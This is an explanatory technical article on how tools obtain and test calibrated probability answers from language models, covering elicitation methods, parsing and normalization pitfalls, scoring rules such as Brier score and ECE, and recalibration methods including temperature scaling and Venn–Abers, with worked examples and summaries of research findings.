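# Calibrated probability answers from tools built on language models: elicitation, providers, mock backends and calibration tests

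## What a calibrated probability answer is

A probability answer is a number between 0 and 1 that software returns instead of, or alongside, a plain answer such as "yes", "no" or "option B". Many tools now get this number by sending a question to a language model and reading a probability off its output. They pass the result to a person or to another program, which may flag a claim or call in a human reviewer once the number crosses a threshold. The answers are calibrated if the probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Checking this requires a collection of answers with known outcomes, because even a calibrated tool's 70% answers should turn out false about three times in ten.

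Tools use three elicitation methods to get a probability from a model. They can read the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, such as "Yes", as its next output. They can ask for a stated probability, which is a number the model writes in its reply. Or they can repeat the question and measure the sampling frequency, which is the share of runs that end in a certain answer. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same model and question.

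### One question on its way through a tool

Take an invented case. A user types "Will the city council approve the tram line before 1 July?" and the tool returns 0.75.

The tool first builds a prompt by wrapping the user's sentence in instructions and perhaps adding today's date or some documents. For a chat model, it also applies a template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's. Any of this can change the probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 480 pairs of questions that differed only in the word "not". The probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should sum to one. When the probabilities were read from the first token of the answer, their sum differed from one by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the model favoured "no" both times. The template matters too. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and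 von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six models how likely a given answer was to be correct. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared in the model's own message instead of the user's.

The prompt then goes to a backend, which is whatever answers the tool's requests. Normally this is a live model reached through a provider, the company or service whose interface the tool calls. A provider that runs an open-weight model made by someone else is called a host. During software testing, the backend may be a mock backend, which returns prepared, random or recorded answers so that developers don't need a live model. A live model may answer the same request differently. Li and his co-authors sent every question twice to Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead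 of text, and identical requests returned slightly different probabilities.

The raw reply is a sentence, a small structured record with a number for "yes" and a number for "no", or a list of possible next tokens with their logprobs (natural logarithms of the token probabilities). Suppose the tram question yields such a list, and the logprobs convert to probabilities of 0.42 for "Yes", 0.18 for "yes", 0.18 for "No" and 0.02 for "no". The remaining 0.20 is on words like "The" or "Based", which might have begun a longer reply.

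The result depends on how the parser, the code that picks the answer out of the reply, treats capitals. If it accepts only the capitalised words, it finds 0.42 against 0.18. If it ignores capitalisation, as Li and colleagues did, it finds 0.60 against 0.20.

When a model replies in writing, it may say "I don't know" or ignore the requested format. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) handles this with a fixed rule that catches a bare "IDK" and a second model that sorts other replies the parser cannot read into answers and non-answers. The sorting agreed with human annotators on all 40 replies in a first check and on 19 of 20 harder ones. It affects the score, because in that paper a wrong answer loses a point and a non-answer loses nothing. A simpler tool may drop the question, try again, or insert a default probability. A default of 0.5 looks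 the same in the records as a model output of 0.5.

The tool then normalizes by dividing each option's probability by the total over all options, so that they sum to one. For the same raw reply, "yes" gets 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 with the tolerant parser, 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 with the strict one, and 0.60 with the tolerant parser if the tool skips the division. The total before division is worth keeping, because a low total means that most of the probability was on text other than an answer.

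If a model returns option probabilities directly, the tool can also check whether they sum to 1. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, allows for a rounding error of half a unit in the last decimal place per option. At two decimals, this allows a deviation of 0.01 for a yes/no question but 0.75 for a question with 150 options. The check is therefore very weak on its own for long lists, so Joy examines the actual deviations separately.

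Before the number reaches the user, the tool may round it or apply a recalibration, which is a correction fitted on questions with known answers. It may also have to subtract the number from 1, and this step causes problems in both tools and papers.

### The event and the answer

An event probability is the chance that something happens, such as the council approving a tram line, whereas confidence in an answer is the chance that the answer is right. If a model is asked whether the council will approve the line and answers "No" with 90% confidence, the event probability is 10%. A tool that stores the 0.9 as the probability of approval records a likely rejection as a likely approval.

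For a yes/no question, the conversion is easy as long as the two probabilities sum to one. If p is the probability of "yes", the tool answers "yes" when p is above 0.5. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is never below 0.5.

The literature uses both quantities, often under the same name. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the probability of the positive class when there are two classes and the probability of the top class when there are more. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use "confidence" to mean the model's estimate of how likely its own answer is to be correct. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a likelihood from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with the average token probability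 of the model's answer on forecasting questions. The average token probability can be high whether the answer is "Yes" or "No", so it can't be used as the probability of the event.

Some raw signals are neither quantity. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses two such signals, P(True) and P(IK). For P(True), the model judges in a fresh chat whether its earlier answer is correct. For P(IK), it judges before answering whether it knows the answer. Both signals come from token probabilities and lie between 0 and 1, but the paper treats neither as a probability of being correct until after recalibration on labelled questions.

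A multiple-choice question has one event probability per option. If a tool returns 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 for options A to D, its answer is A and its confidence is 0.45. Confidence in the top option can be below one half when there are more than two options. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which describes the whole distribution over answers, from confidence, which describes one answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) similarly distinguishes calibration of every option's probability from calibration of the top option's probability alone, which is a weaker requirement. The weaker requirement is enough for a tool that only reports its best guess, but not for a medical triage tool that must act on a 10% chance of the worst option.

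The probabilities of a set of options must sum to one if exactly one option is true. A tool that asks about all the options in one question can enforce this by normalization. A tool that asks "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and so on separately can't guarantee it. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels, asked one at a time, summed to 1.14 on average. Dividing each probability by the sum corrects the total but doesn't show whether any of the probabilities was right. Agreement among related answers is called coherence, and a tool can be coherent without being calibrated. For example, if a tool always gives the first of three labels 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, and gives "the label is not X" one minus the probability of "the label is X", its answers are coherent. They are still not calibrated if the first label is right only a third of the time.

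### How to score a set of answers

Guo and colleagues define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. For event probabilities, the equivalent condition is that the event happens in a fraction p of the cases assigned probability p.

Discrimination is a separate property: how well the probabilities rank true answers above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked true case has a higher probability than a randomly picked false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. Adding the same amount to every probability can ruin calibration but does not change AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion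 in LLM Evaluation*.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome. For N yes/no questions with probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 for yes, 0 for no):

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The score is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, whose original version also added up the squared differences over all options. That version runs from 0 to 2 and is still used for multiple-choice questions. On a yes/no question it is exactly twice the modern score. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reports a score of 0.19 for ten rain forecasts, which would be 0.095 in the modern version.

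The log score uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

log score = (1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Higher log scores are better, and the best possible score is zero. Machine-learning papers usually flip the sign and call the result log loss or negative log-likelihood. A probability of exactly 0 for something that happens scores minus infinity, so a tool that rounds 0.004 down to 0.00 can ruin its average with one answer. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports that, for human forecasters, the tournament site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

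Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class both as strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving her true belief. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the belief is q and the stated number is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at p = q. Someone who believes 0.7 expects 0.21 from stating 0.7 and 0.30 from stating 1. Had the score used plain distance instead of squared distance, stating 1 would have been the better move.

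Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bins of similar probability and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) · |fₘ − cₘ|

where bin m holds nₘ answers, cₘ is their average probability and fₘ is the share that came true. The result depends on the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use ten and Joy uses fifteen. Even the edges differ: Guo's bins include their upper end and Joy's their lower end, which matters for models that like round numbers. ECE is also not a proper score, and a constant answer can bring it to zero.

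A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with average probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated answers fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the probabilities are too high. The plain diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on very few cases. Brier's paper already includes the table needed to draw such a diagram for 85 rain forecasts. In that table, it rained half the time after forecasts of 80% or more.

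None of these measures replaces accuracy, and they may not improve when accuracy does. When Joy had Laya, a small open model, classify user requests through broad categories instead of directly, accuracy on one dataset rose by 9.2 points, but ECE worsened from 0.046 to 0.124.

### Ten answers scored by hand

Suppose that a tool has answered ten yes/no questions and that all the outcomes are known. (Ten is far too few for a real test, since chance alone can move ECE a great deal at that size.)

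| Probability of "yes" | Outcomes | Observed frequency | Gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes, yes, yes, no | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 0.7 | yes, no, no | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.09 + 2 × 0.49 = 1.07 |
| 0.3 | no, no, no | 0.00 | 0.30 | 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 |

The squared errors add up to 2.18, so the Brier score is 0.218. With each row as its own bin, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.367 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.26. The log score is −0.645, compared with −0.693 for answering 0.5 every time.

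AUROC compares each of the four events that happened with each of the six that did not, which makes 24 pairs. The event that happened has the higher probability in 18 pairs and ties in 5. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 20.5 / 24 = 0.85. The tool ranks the events well but is badly calibrated, because its probabilities average 0.66 when only 40% of the events happened.

The ranking is still useful. Replacing 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 with the observed frequencies 0.75, 0.33 and 0 keeps the order, so AUROC stays at 0.85, while ECE drops to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.142. Real recalibration would have to learn the replacement values from other questions, because these were computed from the same outcomes used to score them. Good calibration with poor ranking is harder to repair, because changing the probabilities without changing their order cannot improve the ranking. Wang and colleagues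 trained a model with a reward based on the Brier score and saw ECE fall while AUROC did not improve.

The same ten answers can also be scored as confidence in the tool's own answer. The three at 0.3 become "No" with confidence 0.7, all correct, and join the three "Yes" answers at 0.7, of which one was correct. That bin now has four correct out of six, a gap of only 0.03, and ECE drops from 0.26 to 0.08. AUROC, which now compares correct answers with incorrect ones, drops from 0.85 to 0.55, close to chance. The tool ranked well and was badly calibrated under the first scoring. With the same probabilities, it now looks fairly well calibrated, but its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is 0.218 both ways, because turning a "yes" probability into a "no" probability doesn't change the squared error.

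## Reading the probability of the answer token

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a score, the logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

P(token k) = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Here uₖ is the logit of token k. A tool that reads token probabilities requests the logprobs from the provider at the position where the answer should appear. Not every provider returns logprobs, and those that do usually return them only for the most likely tokens.

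### From logprobs to a probability

Suppose a yes/no question comes back with logprobs of −0.693 for "Yes", −1.897 for "yes" and −1.609 for "No". The tool raises e to the power of each, which gives 0.50, 0.15 and 0.20. The remaining 0.15 is on text that isn't an answer. As in the tram example, the result depends on which spellings the tool counts and whether it normalizes:

| What the tool does | Calculation | Result |
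|---|---|---|
| Adds the variants and normalizes | (0.50 + 0.15) / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.76 |
| Drops "yes" and normalizes | 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) | 0.71 |
| Reports "Yes" as it stands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the claim passes only if the tool counts both spellings. The tool also has to convert the logprobs to probabilities before adding them, because adding the logprobs −0.693 and −1.897 multiplies the two probabilities and gives 0.075 instead of 0.65.

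The lowercase "no" is missing from the list, but its probability may not be zero. If the least likely token on the list has a probability of 0.02, "no" could have up to 0.02, which would lower the estimate from 0.76 to 0.75. The error is small here, but it is larger when the list is short and the missing answer is likely.

Variants of an answer can differ in more than capitals. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, used Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta whose vocabulary has one token for "Yes" at the start of a word and another for "Yes" anywhere else. It has a single token for "positive" but splits "Positive" into "pos" and "itive", so a tool that reads only the first piece would also count words like "possible". When they classified film reviews with "Pos" and "Neg", one of the two forms of "Neg" wasn't in the vocabulary,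 so its score was always zero and calibration suffered. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, numbered their answer options 1 to 4 and also accepted each number with a space in front of it.

Another advantage of letters and numbers is that each option is a single token. In free text, the probability of an answer is spread over all the ways of phrasing it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compare this to a multiple-choice test in which two options are synonyms. A sensible model splits its probability between them, so each looks less likely than the answer they share. To get a single-token answer about a longer text, a tool can ask the model whether the text is true and compute P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), the same normalization as in the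 table.

Normalization divides away the 0.15 that went to other text. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration was much better after this step. The paper rejected its starting hypothesis that the missing probability could be a sign of doubt, finding that it mostly reflected whether a model followed the format of replying with a letter. With the prompt that worked best, the four option letters together held 0.99 of the probability for instruction-tuned models, 0.70 for reasoning models and only 0.24 for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. Google's base model Gemma 3 27B had no option letter among its 20 most likely tokens on any of the 25,316 questions, so there was nothing to normalize.

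Some software supports structured decoding, which forces the reply to be one of the allowed letters. Together with a higher limit on reasoning length, this cut unusable replies from the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B from 6,242 to 58. But Müller and colleagues warn that, with structured decoding, a model that hasn't understood the task will still give valid-looking answers that mean little.

### Calibration before and after post-training

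The probability a model assigns to an answer token may not match how often that answer is right. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5, a leading question-answering model at the time, was not well calibrated despite its high accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested larger models on BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language tasks, with the answer options labelled by letters. The letter probabilities were well calibrated even without worked examples in the prompt, and adding a few examples improved calibration further.

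OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then made the same kind of measurement before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the ECE was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The average gap between confidence and accuracy after post-training, about 7 points, is tolerable for many uses but about ten times larger than before. In the same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reported that answers GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers at a similar probability from its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

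One explanation is the training objective. Pretraining minimizes log loss, which is a strictly proper score, so a model does best by giving each token its true probability. Later stages often reward replies that people prefer, and people can prefer a reply even when the model's probability for it is inaccurate. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this explanation by comparing three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example dialogues, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This supports the explanation only indirectly for answer tokens, because the paper grouped answers by meaning before scoring them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point to how developers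 score models, since most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess can only raise the score.

Another problem, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note, is that chat models tend to begin replies with words such as "Certainly" or "Sure". A tool that reads the first token of such a reply measures the probability of an opening word instead of the answer.

Müller and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 test on models from several providers, using four sets of multiple-choice questions that ranged from factual recall to graduate-level science. Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families because, as plots of individual answers show, many tuned models put almost all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. The Mistral models were an exception. ECE was also higher on questions that require several steps of reasoning than on factual questions.

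This polarization, as the paper calls it, can stay hidden because a constant answer can bring ECE to zero. A model that gives nearly every answer a probability of 0.95 looks well calibrated on questions it gets right 95% of the time, so a developer who tests only on easy questions would miss the problem. On a harder set, where the model is right 60% of the time, the same probabilities produce an ECE of 0.35.

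### When the answer comes after a long text

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and that working has usually determined the answer by the time they reach the answer token. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) pre-registered a comparison between the ECE of token probabilities and that of stated confidence. But when the working contained a phrase like "the answer should be: C", the probability of C at the end was heavily biased. The token probability then mostly measures how likely the model is to copy its own conclusion, and it would be high even if that conclusion were wrong.

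The effect varies between models. In the tests by Müller and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their answer probabilities were concentrated on it, as in ordinary chat models. Qwen3 and smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 compared several options in their working. Their probabilities stayed more spread out, and their calibration was about as good as that of the corresponding base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't confirm it without access to the training details.

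Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured discrimination instead. In four models without reasoning, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, better than the models' stated confidence. For reasoning models, Kumaran read the option probabilities at a checkpoint during or just after the reasoning. The advantage disappeared in these models, and stated confidence did better in four of seven combinations of model and dataset.

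A tool can also use the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that this gave a lower ECE than the answer token alone for every model and dataset tested. Right and wrong replies differed only slightly at each token, but the differences added up over the length of the working. In the paper, the geometric mean of the token probabilities often did better than the ordinary average, probably because a single improbable step can be a sign of a mistake and lowers the geometric mean more. For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70, while the geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 0.52.

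Even so, not every token in the working is a good source of confidence. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) scored token probabilities step by step and found that ECE rose with each step. Confidence stayed above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and its rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17. The paper had to judge early steps by whether the final answer was correct, so a sound step counted as wrong if a later mistake spoiled the answer. Still, the result is a reason to test the average token probability over a whole reply on questions with known answers before using it as the probability that an answer is correct.

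### Option letters and their order

If a tool moves the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from A to C, the model may give that answer a different probability. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, attribute this mainly to token bias, which means that the model gives some option letters more probability regardless of the text beside them. Position bias, a preference for certain places in the list, has a smaller effect that varies between models and tasks.

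The obvious remedy is to ask again with the options in another order and average the results. Suppose a question about the capital of Norway has the options Oslo and Bergen, and a weak model gives Oslo a probability of 0.80 when it is option A but 0.50 when it is option B. The average is 0.65. With two options, this doubles the number of calls. Four options have 24 possible orders, so a test of 1,000 questions would take 24,000 calls to cover them all. Rotating the list so that each option appears once under each letter takes only 4,000. Rotation balances the letters, but each option mostly keeps the same neighbours.

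Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, avoids most of these calls. It estimates how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the answer beside it, and removes that share from the prediction. In the Oslo example, the odds for Oslo were 4 to 1 as option A and 1 to 1 as option B. If the letter A doubles the odds of the answer beside it and B halves them, the model's odds for Oslo itself are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Once the tool has estimated this effect, it can correct further questions from a single call each. PriDe can estimate the bias without the correct answers, and the estimate carried over between subject areas. However, a fixed correction for letters can't remove a position bias that changes from task to task.

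Instead of correcting the token probabilities, a tool could let the model write out its answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two approaches and concluded that instruction-tuned models are more robust to such changes than their first tokens suggest. A written answer helps with choosing an option but doesn't provide a probability. Option order also still affects newer models. Kumaran and colleagues ran each question 20 times on GPT-4o with the options shuffled, and attribute part of the variation in accuracy and confidence to the positions of the answers.

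Müller and colleagues avoided the issue in another part of their study by asking about each option separately, which took four calls per question.

### Recalibration on questions with known answers

Averaging over orders removes one source of error but doesn't make the result calibrated. To calibrate it, a developer needs questions with known answers. She runs them through the finished tool, with the model, prompt and parser that users will get, and records each raw probability with the outcome. She fits a correction on one part of these records and measures ECE and the Brier score on the rest. The methods below differ only in the form of the correction.

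**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. The same works with logprobs, because they differ from the logits only by a constant that cancels out. For a yes/no question it is easiest to start from the log-odds, s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and compute

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/T)).

The reading of 0.76 from the first example has log-odds of 1.18, and dividing those by T = 2 gives a probability of 0.64. Values of T above 1 move probabilities towards 0.5, and values below 1 move them towards 0 or 1. The developer usually picks the T with the lowest log loss. This T is separate from the temperature setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, although both use the same formula.

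Kumaran and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option factual questions. They chose the T that gave the lowest ECE, which was 4.1. This is a large correction. It lowers a raw probability of 0.99 to 0.57 when the rest is spread evenly over the other options. After scaling, the ECE was 0.046 and the AUROC was 0.90. They seem to have measured both on the questions used to choose T, which tends to make the ECE look too low. On another 1,000 questions, the scaled confidence still tracked the error rate closely. The AUROC may be less typical, since a separate paper by Kumaran, which includes GPT-4o and uses questions from the same source, reports no AUROC above 0.80 for models without reasoning.

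The method can't correct much because it has only one parameter, T. For yes/no questions, a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so a model that leans towards "yes" will still do so. The ranking of the answers also stays the same, and so does AUROC. With four options the ranking can change, although Kumaran and colleagues assume it doesn't. At T = 2, a top probability of 0.73 with the rest spread evenly over three options falls to 0.49, whereas an even split between two options stays at 0.50, so the two questions swap places in the ranking.

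**Platt scaling** adds a second parameter, which can correct a lean:

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))).

The developer fits a and b by logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes/no outcome from a score. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.4, the 0.76 becomes 0.55. Setting b to zero and a to 1/T gives temperature scaling.

**Isotonic regression** drops the fixed curve and only requires that a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. Suppose there are five known answers:

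| Raw score | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The "yes" at 0.62 comes before a "no" at 0.71, which breaks the rule, so the method pools the two and gives both their average outcome. It can fit any rising pattern, but it needs far more than five answers. With only five, it turns a raw score of 0.80 into a probability of 1.

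### The Venn–Abers method

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) describes a method, based on isotonic regression, that exposes this kind of overconfidence. For every new question, the method fits the regression twice, once as if the answer were "no" and once as if it were "yes", and returns both resulting probabilities.

Suppose a new question has a raw score of 0.76 and is added to the five known answers above. If it counts as a "no", the outcomes in order of score are no, yes, no, no, yes, yes. The method pools the second to fourth outcomes, one of which is a "yes", so the lower probability p₀ is 0.33. If it counts as a "yes", nothing above 0.71 breaks the rule, and the upper probability p₁ is 1. The gap is wide because five answers are too few to settle much. A gap can be narrow even when the answer is doubtful. Giovannotti and Gammerman give the example of whether the band System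 of a Down has two singers, for which the method returned 0.493 and 0.507. It had 2,500 known answers to work from, so this near-even estimate is well supported.

Most tools need one number. The usual formula is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁),

which gives 0.60 for the pair 0.33 and 1. It comes from the log score. If the answer turns out to be "yes", stating p instead of p₁ costs ln(p₁/p). If it turns out to be "no", stating p instead of p₀ costs ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)). The formula makes the two costs equal, which keeps the larger one as small as possible.

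Giovannotti and Gammerman tried the method on Llama 2 7B with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, using 2,541 questions for fitting and 10,156 for testing. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in both token forms, with and without normalization, and compared the Venn–Abers results with temperature scaling over a wide range of temperatures. Temperature scaling was erratic. For the start-of-word tokens, the best temperature was about 1.8 without normalization and about 33 with it. For the other token form without normalization, no temperature gave a low ECE. The Venn–Abers probabilities had a low ECE in all these cases, except at temperatures below 1, and the AUROC barely changed.

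The experiment is good evidence against relying on a single temperature. It doesn't show that the second regression is worth adding, because the authors didn't compare the method with Platt scaling or ordinary isotonic regression. With 2,541 known answers, isotonic regression alone might have done about as well. The authors also don't establish how few known answers would be enough.

A limited guarantee of calibration sets the method apart. Vovk and Petej proved that for Venn predictors, the wider class to which the method belongs, one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. It is p₁ if the answer turns out to be "yes" and p₀ if it turns out to be "no", so nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The single number from the formula has no such guarantee, although it must be close to the calibrated probability when p₀ and p₁ are close together.

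Giovannotti (2022) explains in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* that the theorem also assumes the examples are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that the order of the known answers and the new question carries no information, as with cards in a shuffled deck. The assumption fails if the developer fits the correction on trivia but users ask about contracts, if the provider replaces the model, or if someone rewrites the prompt. Questions about future events are a hard case, because the known answers all come from an earlier period. The other methods have no such theorem, but their corrections become less accurate for the same reasons.

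Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. A tool could meet it while being overconfident about medicine and underconfident about sport.

Recalibration can't repair a poor ranking, so it does little for the polarized models described above, whose raw scores barely differ between right and wrong answers. Kapoor and colleagues instead trained the models themselves on answers marked as right or wrong, and report that about a thousand marked answers were enough to beat the usual prompting and sampling methods. Adding a term to the training objective to keep predictions close to the original model's cut the ECE from 0.30 to 0.11 on average over six models. This training requires access to a model's weights, while the methods above need only its probabilities.

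## Asking the model for a number, once or many times

All of these corrections start from a raw probability, but many providers return only text. A tool can then ask the model to state a probability, which works with any model that follows instructions and often takes only one call. The stated probability also applies to the claim as a whole, whereas token probabilities depend on the wording. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Every word fits the words around it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the claim is false.

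The stated number is still text, though, and nothing makes it match how often such answers are right.

### How to word the request

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a probability together:

> Which planet has the most moons? Give your best answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is correct. Write nothing else.

A reply such as "Saturn, 0.9" gives the model's confidence in its answer. For an event such as the tram vote, the prompt can ask for the probability of approval, so the tool doesn't have to calculate it from the model's confidence in a yes or no answer.

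A tool can also ask for several guesses:

> Which planet has the most moons? Give your four best answers, each with the probability that it is correct.

If the model gives Saturn 0.75, Jupiter 0.20 and two other planets 0.02 each, the tool returns Saturn with 0.75. Listing alternatives is meant to make the model leave some probability for them. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind with two guesses. Another of its prompts asks for fewer than five candidates with probabilities that sum to 1.0, and always includes "None of the above" to cover the chance that every listed guess is wrong.

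The last variant uses a second call to rate the first answer:

> Question: Which planet has the most moons? Proposed answer: Saturn. How likely is it that the proposed answer is correct?

Xiong and colleagues send this in a new chat, because people often find mistakes in other people's answers more easily than in their own. A new chat also avoids the higher percentages that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found when the answer appears in the model's own message.

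### The first large tests

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. These are the ECEs for GPT-3.5:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
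| Sampling frequency over 10 runs | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with a probability each | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, then the probability in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |

The authors describe the first row as the model's own probability for its answer. Many of these models didn't return token probabilities, so the authors estimated this probability by asking each question ten times and taking the fraction of responses that gave the most common answer. Their main result is therefore that stated probabilities are often better calibrated than these sampling frequencies. They also define ECE with squared gaps, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in other papers.

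Asking for four guesses instead of one helped most on the harder datasets. For GPT-4, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.201 to 0.056 on SciQ, but raised it from 0.024 to 0.041 on TriviaQA, where a single guess was already well calibrated. Step-by-step explanations didn't improve calibration. Stated probabilities weren't always better calibrated than sampling. On SciQ, Claude 1 had an ECE of 0.265 when it stated a probability for one guess and 0.216 with sampling.

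Tian and colleagues also let the models choose a phrase such as "Almost certain" or "Likely", then replaced each phrase with the measured accuracy of the answers given with it. This gave GPT-3.5 an ECE of 0.125 on TruthfulQA, far below the figures in the table. However, the method needs questions with known answers, which a developer could use to recalibrate the numbers instead. Asking for two guesses and then applying temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.115.

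Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 70B on eight datasets, from arithmetic to professional law. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was much lower than the stated confidence. This clustering is a problem for any tool that applies a confidence threshold. If half of all answers come with "95%", they all pass or all fail, and the tool can't use the number to rank them for checking.

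One remedy was to ask for a confidence in each step of the working and multiply the results. Five steps at 95% give 77%. The product falls as the number of steps grows, so splitting the same working into more steps lowers the confidence. Suitable prompts reduced ECE considerably but did less for discrimination. Methods with access to the model's internals weren't much better at discrimination than those without, with AUROCs of 0.605 and 0.522 respectively, both close to chance.

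### Reasoning models still state high numbers

Small open reasoning models show the same clustering. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated confidences were concentrated at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

Training with a reward based on the Brier score didn't remove this habit in Qwen3-8B. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a difficult set, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues explain this with the formula for the training update. If the model writes confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the update to the logit of that value is proportional to

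πᵢ (uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating the value and J is the average reward over all values. Even if 0.3 would earn a much better reward than 0.95, the update is tiny when the model almost never writes 0.3.

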